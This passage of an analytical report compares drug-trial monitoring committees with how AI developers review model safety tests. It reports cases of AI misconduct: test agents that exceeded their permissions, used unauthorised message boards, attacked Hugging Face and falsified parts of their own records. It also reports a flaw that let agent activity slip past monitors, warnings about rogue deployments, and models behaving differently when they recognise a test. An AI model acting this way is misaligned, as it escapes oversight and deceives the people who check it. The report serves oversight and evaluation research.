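| Who appoints | Sponsor | Company leaders | Foundation's board | Company | Company, with the Trust's approval | Company |
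| Employees or shareholders? | Neither, apart from trivial holdings | Employees | Not employees; the Foundation owns a stake | Employees | Neither | Employees |
| See raw results? | Yes, by arm | Mainly staff reports | Can demand information | Can ask for them | Full report; raw data not promised | Mainly a safety case |
| Who prepares the evidence | Independent statistician | Company staff | Company staff | Company staff | Company staff | Company staff |
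| Thresholds set in advance? | Yes, usually as numbers | Yes, in words | Yes, but can be stricter | Yes, mostly in words | Same as the executives | Yes, in words |
| Advise or decide? | Advise | Advise | Can halt a release | Decide | Comment | Decide |
| What is published | Little, often only a sentence in the trial's paper | Its verdict on thresholds, in reports on new models | Little | Redacted Risk Report | Their comments, without confidential details | Summaries of tests |

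The biggest difference is who prepares the evidence. In a trial, the sponsor's staff collect the data, but someone else compares the arms. At all three AI companies, employees design the tests, run them, score the answers and write the report, so even a strict board committee would be judging a summary written by people whose colleagues want to release the model. The main exception is the embedded assessors, who are new.

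The people with the most detailed knowledge are employees. Anthropic's outside reviewers are the most independent, but they can only comment after the decision. OpenAI's board committee has some distance from the company and the power to stop a release, which on paper makes it the strongest body in the table. How useful that power is depends on whether the committee hears about a problem early enough and in enough detail.

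A monitoring committee has little formal power either, but CTTI wants regulators to be told when a sponsor overrules one. Under the three developers' frameworks, a chief executive could overrule an internal adviser without anyone outside the company finding out.

### What the law adds

Laws on frontier AI have largely grown out of the companies' own policies, which GovAI notes became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The laws therefore tend to require developers to write down and follow a process, but leave much of its content up to them.

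The European Union goes furthest on outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its models. It doesn't need the independent evaluators if the model is at least about as safe as one already fully assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. METR (2025) has written an example framework for a hypothetical developer based mainly on this chapter, much as DAMOCLES wrote a model charter for monitoring committees.

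The first exception could apply to many releases. A developer that releases a slightly improved model every two months can argue each time that the new model is no more dangerous than the last, and the developer makes that judgment first. After several releases, the latest model could be much more advanced than the one outsiders tested, unless the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, objects.

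Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the law does not require them to hire any, so a developer could probably comply by reporting that its own staff did all the work. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a major model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI each address the law's requirements in a separate compliance document.

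Illinois's SB 315 concerns the annual audits that California left out. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. Anthropic already commissions a yearly check of its procedures, and a legal requirement to do so would mostly catch missed deadlines and missing documents. An auditor with the authority to examine test results could ask whether 12 tasks out of 20 should have counted.

The remaining commitments are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for laws that cover auditing and embedded evaluators (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

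Drug trial sponsors often appoint monitoring committees even when the law doesn't require them, because they want to satisfy the FDA. An AI developer in the United States risks much less by choosing weak reviewers, because it doesn't have to convince an agency of its test results before selling a model.

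## How AI developers' review has worked in practice

Few decisions by AI developers' review bodies are public in any detail, and most of those became public indirectly. A lawyer questioned the chair of OpenAI's safety committee in court, a watchdog complained about one model, and another company reported an attack that turned out to have come from OpenAI's own tests. The exception is Anthropic, which described one difficult judgment itself and let outsiders examine it. Like the case histories of drug trials, these cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

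### Two formal delays

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has ever delayed a model is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the transcript, Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed models, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

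Kolter was under oath, and a campaign critical of OpenAI accepts his account, but he was describing his own committee's work. Outsiders cannot judge that work because they do not know which models he meant, why the committee wanted more time, how long the delays lasted or whether the models were any safer afterwards. They also do not know how many models the committee has reviewed since it began in 2024, so they cannot tell whether two delays is a large or small share.

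The company's lack of pushback is only mildly reassuring. The company may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked for delays only when they would do the company little harm.

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help them oversee the company. The campaign values the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, which a long delay could reduce. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The campaign takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. It may be reading too much into the remark, since Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers.

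### The decision to resume testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

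OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the evaluation before that. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated and fixed a weakness, then approved a restart on 7 July. The attack began within days. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

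The decision to restart is the closest known parallel to a monitoring committee deciding whether to suspend a trial after an early sign of harm. The developer's employees made that decision, so they were judging a problem in their own company's systems. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee took part or had been told about the earlier warnings.

The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Staff at a large AI company presumably see many odd results that turn out not to matter, and the committee in CAST, the heart-rhythm trial, also chose to wait after its first alarming figures. But CAST's coordinating centre checked the numbers every month while the committee waited. OpenAI has acknowledged that its automated monitors, which read the models' reasoning, did not run on the evaluations in this incident.

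Afterwards OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee the company's investigation. That is a natural job for the committee, but an awkward one if it had known about the warnings in May and June, because it would be overseeing an inquiry into its own response to them.

The committee's next major decision was about Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company slowed its training in August and restarted its largest training run on the 28th. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but it had not. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was therefore improvising the safeguards.

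OpenAI has since released Astra. The committee could have halted the release, so it presumably accepted the safeguards, but the release alone doesn't show what evidence it saw or what conditions it set. A trial monitoring committee's "continue as planned" reveals equally little at the time, but the complete results usually follow, and the FDA can ask for the minutes of the closed sessions. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the document that defines its committee's authority.

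### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need extra safeguards?

The other kind of judgment, whether a case meets a definition, caused a public dispute in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that under OpenAI's framework this rating called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

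In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

This defence depends on two judgments that OpenAI made itself. The first was what its own rule meant, and OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The second was whether the model was autonomous enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests, confirmed by "internal expert judgments", including those of its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

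OpenAI may well have read the rule as it was intended. But the company did not explain the ambiguous wording until the safety report it published with the model, so it cannot show that it would have read the rule the same way if the model had seemed more autonomous. The advisory group's members also knew which model they were judging and what would follow if they found it autonomous.

Outsiders could check part of this. They could measure how long the model worked without help, because it was on sale, but they could not read the experts' opinions or find out whether any of them disagreed.

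OpenAI had its release date at stake and could also be fined if it had violated California's SB 53. The state's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Seven months later, the campaign Not For Private Gain still said only that "some have claimed" there was a violation. The campaign had no reason to play the matter down, since Nathan Calvin, one of its signatories, had criticised OpenAI's reading in February.

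### Sixteen colleagues and a threshold

Anthropic faced a similar problem that month with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time had a threshold for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The *System Card* (2026) published with the model describes how Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold.

One internal team at Anthropic tested Opus 4.6's research skills and wrote a report, which a second team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of the automated tests for Anthropic to rule this out easily, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of them believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher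 within three months.

It was reasonable to ask these 16 people, since few outsiders know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does, but they worked for the company whose product they were judging. They also seem to have found it hard to measure the model's effect on their own work, as their estimates of their productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey more closely, which Anthropic also used as the main evidence in its February Risk Report. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, saw the questions, which the public had not seen. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it.

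The survey was also far from blind. Employees read in its opening line that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might nudge people to rate the model as less capable.

Five of the 16 had initially given some other answer, and Anthropic reached the count of zero only after contacting them. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR objected to this and expected Anthropic to correct it.

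METR considered the follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the unwelcome answers is biased even if every conversation is fair. If one of the five and two of the other 11 had misread the question, following up with only the five would correct one mistake and leave two. A trial that asked its adjudicators to review heart attacks in the drug group but not in the placebo group would be biased in the same way.

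METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this, and relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any key field. Such outside evidence is useful for checking whether a verdict was right, but Anthropic's executives could not have had the evidence from public use when they made the decision, and it would have come too late if the verdict had been wrong.

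A wrong verdict would probably have done limited damage. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a report arguing that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every model more capable than its predecessor, so that it would not have to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". This is a sensible response to a threshold that nobody can measure well, because nobody gains much by distorting the verdict if the company takes the precaution either way.

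In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz was dismayed that Anthropic had released the model on the basis of an employee survey. He agreed that Anthropic could release it with the safeguards it had chosen, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He also thought every other developer's system was worse.

According to the same system card, Anthropic changed a numerical threshold. In one test of biological ability, experts write a laboratory protocol with the model's help, and graders count the critical errors out of a possible 18. Fewer errors mean a more dangerous model. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model would have to help people much more to trigger the warning. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so it passed under both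 thresholds. The next model's average might fall between them, and Anthropic would then have to explain why it had changed a threshold that its own model would otherwise have failed.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on that document, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best tests no longer provided much information. Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after finding that one of its automated filters had had a gap for 11 months. The company reported this mistake itself, but no reviewer seems to have caught it in that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR has since reviewed two of the report's sections.

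### The terms on which outsiders looked

METR worked on the February review from early March to late April 2026. Because this was a pilot, Anthropic could veto publication as well as redact sensitive information. It did neither, and METR wants companies in future reviews to have only the right to redact. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared.

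A review like this depends on documents the company supplies. In another pilot, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also found new vulnerabilities.

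Such a test gives much firmer evidence than reading a report, because a vulnerability exists regardless of what the company or the tester would prefer. But one person with three weeks and access to part of a system can prove only that it has weaknesses, not that few remain.

METR has also assessed several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of the main conclusions was that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. This largely matches the attack on Hugging Face in July, except that OpenAI had launched those agents itself. The warning evidently did not lead OpenAI to make sure that its monitors were running on the July test.

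The table compares these terms with those of the inquiry that followed the attack. The last column's description of the companies' rights is from a METR thread that Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reposted.

| | Review of Anthropic's February report | Inquiry at OpenAI | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | METR | Two people from METR, one from Redwood Research | METR |
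| Time | Early March to late April 2026 | Six days on site | Covers mid-February to mid-March 2026 |
| Unpublished evidence | Survey questions, an internal review, answers to METR's questions | About 1,300 records of agents' work, 1.2 million message-board entries, talks with nine researchers | Internal models and company information |
| Company's power over the text | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | Redact any non-public information | Approve which non-public evidence appears, with no editorial control |
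| Redactions | None | None important, except where the text notes them | None important, except where the text notes them |

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry at OpenAI is the best-documented outside investigation of an AI company's failure so far. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed its terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use one of its models for free to analyse the data. They estimate that this access was worth about $400,000. It was more a tool for the work than a reward, though only OpenAI could provide it for free.

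OpenAI also set the review period, which officially ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the inquiry as limited to the week that began on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which had begun in May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

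They answered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI had requested one of the questions, on whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behavior. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They could therefore report a great deal about the agents but almost nothing about the people who had decided to restart the tests.

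OpenAI published its own report on the same day and wrote that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped validate its key findings, and that the METR and Redwood inquiry had informed its analysis. Wijk and colleagues had not seen this report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. A reader who knew only that independent researchers had investigated might assume they had endorsed the company's account.

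Critics object that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. They also doubt that an inquiry is independent if the company can remove material from the text and decide whether to invite the same people back. The second objection is serious. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's feedback also led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone, so outsiders cannot tell how the first draft read. But they published the terms, listed what they had not covered, and described OpenAI's agents as knowingly doing things they were not allowed to do, and a team controlled by OpenAI would probably have written a gentler report.

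Like a blinded adjudication committee, the investigators depended on which cases they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, detailed records of what each agent did, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for their authors. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and found the authors of a quarter of them.

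Most of the relevant agents were therefore missing from the first set. Nothing suggests that OpenAI hid them deliberately. OpenAI responded by inviting the team back and supplying a much larger set, chosen with a simpler search. The investigators estimated that the agents in that set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Like Duke's search for missed heart attacks in RECORD, this check worked because a second record of events existed. The original plan was for only two days on site, and the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit.

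Even with more data, the investigators could not test how the model behind about 95% of the activity would behave in slightly different circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. They could only read what it had done. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. Every example the investigators found was small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

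The investigators caution that they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too many for three people to read. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. One analysis left out that an agent's behavior had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies from the copies but were not confident that they would have caught them. They also say that, without AI, an inquiry like this would have been impossible in the time they had.

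## Which parts of the trial structure could work in AI testing

No frontier AI developer seems to have put its dangerous-capability tests before a data monitoring committee or a blinded adjudication committee, so the case for doing so rests on analogy with trials. The trial evidence is stronger for blinding assessors than for monitoring committees. Assessors who know which treatment a patient received can judge a subjective outcome differently. AI tests have the same weakness, because graders usually know whose model they are judging and often have to decide whether an answer was good enough. The evidence for monitoring committees is mostly case histories, and much of a committee's influence comes from a licensing regulator that AI developers don't face.

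### Members, analysts and early results

The rule against equity is the easiest part to copy, and Anthropic already says that its evaluators should not hold any. A committee member without shares loses no money if a release slips by three months, but members can also receive money after their work is done, as VIGOR's chair did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for auditors who want to join a developer and for developers' employees who want to become auditors. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

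AI developers have no close counterpart to a trial's independent statistician. An analyst who did not report to the product team could receive the raw transcripts directly and run new analyses without asking permission. The usual concern that an outsider may not understand the data is more serious here than in a drug trial. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, it found that changing one setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The analyst should probably work inside the company, with an employee's access, but be paid and managed by someone outside it.

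A monitoring committee also sees results while there is still time to act. Until recently, outsiders often tested an AI model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A committee would need results from checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and from the company's own use of the model.

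The rule that hides interim results from the sponsor doesn't transfer to AI testing, because engineers need test results to train a model safely. A narrower version might work, in which the committee keeps some test tasks private so that the developer can't train the model, even by accident, to look safe on them.

### How much proof of danger to require

In the earlier example, the model completed 12 of 20 biological tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Suppose the developer's framework calls for safeguards if a model can complete at least half of all tasks of this kind. A developer that required proof of danger would add safeguards only at 15 or more successes, when the whole range is above half, while one that required proof of safety would add them unless the model completed 5 or fewer.

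If the developer waits for 15 successes before applying safeguards, a model with a true success rate of 60% will go without them 87% of the time. If the developer acts at 10, where the best estimate of the success rate reaches 50%, that model will go without them only 13% of the time. Acting at 10 also causes more false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 40% will reach 10 about a quarter of the time.

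Trials accept weaker proof of harm than of benefit, and the argument for doing so is at least as strong in AI testing, because a false alarm delays the developer while a missed danger mostly harms people who never agreed to take part. But the developer's first response to an alarm should take little time and effort, such as running 100 more tasks, or the developer will have a strong reason to dispute every alarm. The developer should also write down the number of extra tasks before the test.

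Delaying publication could also be useful in AI testing, but for a different reason than in drug trials. A report on a hole in a model's safeguards could help people exploit it before the company repairs it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable if the delay has a fixed limit, after which the assessors publish even if the company hasn't finished. In the EXCEL trial, the investigators chose when to publish, and the figures came out only after the guideline writers had made their decision. People may also be using the model during the delay, so the committee should be free to announce a serious problem at once and give the details later.

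### Grading transcripts blind

Suppose the developer runs each of the 20 tasks 30 times, and its staff judge slightly under half of the 600 transcripts successful. An independent analyst draws 150 transcripts at random from the automatic log of every run, including runs that staff abandoned. The analyst adds 150 transcripts of an older model attempting the same tasks, removes names, dates and other identifying details, and shuffles all 300 transcripts.

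Two biologists then independently judge each transcript against a written definition of success, such as whether an amateur who followed the answer would complete the step. A third settles disagreements. None of them knows which model wrote the transcript, when the developer plans to release it or which verdict would trigger safeguards. The analyst counts each model's successes and reports the totals to the committee. The results might look like this.

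| | Staff's verdict | Blinded graders' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 72 of 150 (48%) | 86 of 150 (57%) |
| Older model | 45 of 150 (30%) | 47 of 150 (31%) |

A more generous reading of the definition would probably have raised both models' scores. The biologists raised almost only the new model's score, which suggests that the staff were reluctant to count successes that could delay a release. The new model may also have written more borderline answers, so the committee should read the disputed transcripts before accusing anyone of bias.

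Blinding stops graders from favoring their company's product, or from becoming stricter as the count nears the threshold. It works equally well against bias in a critic who expects to find danger. Random sampling stops the developer from choosing the transcripts. When OpenAI chose them after the Hugging Face attack, the first set it supplied left out most of the relevant agents. But a sample can only include what was logged, just as a blinded committee in a heart trial can only judge the heart attacks referred to it.

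The most serious remaining bias is weak elicitation, or failing to get the model to do its best. If staff give the model poor instructions, too little time or no useful tools, it will fail tasks it could have completed, and blinded graders will correctly mark those tasks as failed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. One remedy is to have a separate team run the tests and pay that team a bonus for every task the model completes.

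Graders' honest mistakes also matter more here than in a drug trial, because they change the count that the committee compares with a fixed threshold. In a drug trial, equal error rates in both arms cannot create a difference between them. Graders who missed a quarter of all successes would turn a true rate of 60% into 45%, and the model would pass. The analyst can check for this by mixing in transcripts whose correct verdict is known. Graders may also recognise a model by its style, so the analyst should ask them to guess which model wrote each transcript and see whether they do better than chance.

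### Trials of people using AI

Two studies of "uplift" show that blinded grading is already practical. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other public tools.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues tested an unreleased model for Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They asked 527 people with at most modest scientific training to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had only an ordinary search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help on a second day. At least two technical experts and two specialists in fields such as terrorism scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. If their scores differed by more than a preset amount, another expert joined them.

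Amazon's thresholds require strong proof of danger, which is the reverse of trial practice. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. If each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Only the radiological plans met the standard. The chemical plans did not, although experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of cases and the operational side of revised plans improved.

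Amazon then retrained the model, updated its filters and repeated the test, and reports that the model no longer crossed the thresholds. The blinded result therefore led to new safeguards before a wider release, but Amazon's own team had helped to set the thresholds, run the study and judge whether the changes worked.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. The novices worked on harmless versions of the steps for building a virus and submitted their samples under secret codes. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' together before anyone tested them.

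The blinding was useful when the researchers lowered one success threshold fivefold after the trial ended. Such a change would normally look suspicious, but they made it before learning who was in which group, so they could not have known which group it would help.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that the models were safe. Those models are also now well over a year old.

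Hong and colleagues list an ethics committee and an advisory board as the trial's overseers, but no monitoring committee. A blinded panel of three decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis, but it did not judge whether they had succeeded. The advisory board authorised publication, and one of its members represented the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers and a funder of the trial. The participants faced little danger, so they had little need for a monitoring committee. But if novices with AI had started succeeding at a high rate in the fourth week, a committee could have warned the developers a month before the trial ended.

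Uplift trials also have a problem that drug trials mostly avoid. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, people in the control group can go home and use a commercial AI model to prepare. In Hong's trial, 4 of the 76 admitted to doing so occasionally. Such use narrows the gap between the groups and makes the model look safer than it is, and blinding the graders does not correct this.

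### Six objections

Unlike drug trials, many AI tests have no comparison arm and no stable endpoint. The missing comparison is partly fixable, because uplift trials have a control group and older models can serve as one in automated tests. The unstable endpoint is harder to fix. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests did not capture. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and then restored limited use. A committee could have reviewed the decision to restore access, but no boundary set in advance would have covered the failures. Statistical rules that depend on accumulating events will also rarely apply, because a catastrophe may happen once or never. The practice of naming the judges and the rules beforehand transfers best.

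Models change much faster than drugs. If a committee took a year to judge a model, the company would already have replaced it. This is a strong argument against running a large human trial for every release, but a much weaker one against blinded grading, which could take days. The committee could oversee a company rather than a single model, just as the safety team in the FDA's 2024 draft may follow one drug across several trials. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

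Few experts on frontier AI have no ties to the companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned it down. Drug companies similarly complain that independent experts on rare diseases are scarce, and the complaint is probably more justified for frontier AI. Blinded grading eases the shortage, because someone grading biological tasks needs to know biology, not how AI companies work. Amazon's study used 46 technical experts. Ties also matter less when graders can't tell which company's model wrote an answer. The committee would need only a handful of people.

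A developer may reasonably fear that outsiders will leak its secrets. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Having outsiders work on site reduces the risk. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable room and read-only access to its systems, and a developer could do the same. Transcripts about biological weapons should stay in such a room anyway.

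Blinding the graders does not stop a model from recognising a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being tested affects how they behave. A model that recognised a test might behave well only while being tested, or hide what it can do. No full solution exists yet, but the best available option is to sample transcripts from real use inside the company as well as from tests, since a model has less reason to suspect a test when it is doing ordinary work. This helps in judging how a model behaves, but much less in judging dangerous abilities, because few employees will ask it to make a weapon.

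The last objection is that an AI testing committee has no licensing regulator to back it up, whereas a drug trial committee has the FDA. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Sending the committee's advice to a body with power, such as OpenAI's board committee, would partly address this. A contract could also require the company to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the advice. Insurers and government buyers could add pressure, as Brundage and colleagues propose. These substitutes are weaker than a licence, and a company in close competition with others might ignore them all.

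### Audits, embedded assessors and government examiners

Internal audit would be the least disruptive alternative. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes it as a team inside the company that checks how well the company manages risk and reports to the board instead of senior management. The team could also take complaints from whistleblowers. This would provide an analyst outside the product team, but the auditors would still be employees, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixed version, in which a chief auditor employed by the company brings in outside specialists.

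The third-party auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose would supply the outside members of a monitoring committee. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety claims, and would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. But an audit mainly establishes whether a company's claims and practices meet a standard, while a monitoring committee recommends what to do next.

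Embedded assessments have progressed fastest. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to them, and Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

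OpenAI's programme comes close to an interim review in one respect. Mowshowitz reports that METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and set its own priorities within the agreed scope. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role closer to a contractor's.

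Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks the access is too narrow. She told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards for such work exist yet. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a way to raise serious concerns with the board and eventually with government. By contrast, the pilots with Apollo and Transluce both have a fixed end.

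Government examiners would add a legal right to enter and somebody with the power to act, the two things the other designs most lack. US law already provides for on-site inspection of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. Examiners also don't depend on the company for fees or repeat invitations. But governments may lack the necessary expertise and speed, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, and examiners could come under political pressure.

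| Trial function | Internal audit | Third-party audit | Embedded assessment | Government examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders without equity | No | Yes | Yes, under Anthropic's rule | Yes, with ordinary conflict rules |
| Analyst outside the product team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results during training | Possible | Possible, with continuous monitoring | Yes, in METR's work at OpenAI | If the law allows it |
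| Thresholds set in advance | Checks the company's own | Auditors can choose measures | Not for releases | A law could set them |
| Someone with power hears the advice | The board | Mostly boards and readers of the report | Boards, if companies agree | Yes |

All four could use blinded grading, and each could start without the others. The most practical combination for now is to have embedded assessors draw the random samples, pay outside experts to grade them blind, and send the results to a board committee that can stop a release. Examiners could later take over cases where the company and the committee disagree.

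### A pilot that could fail

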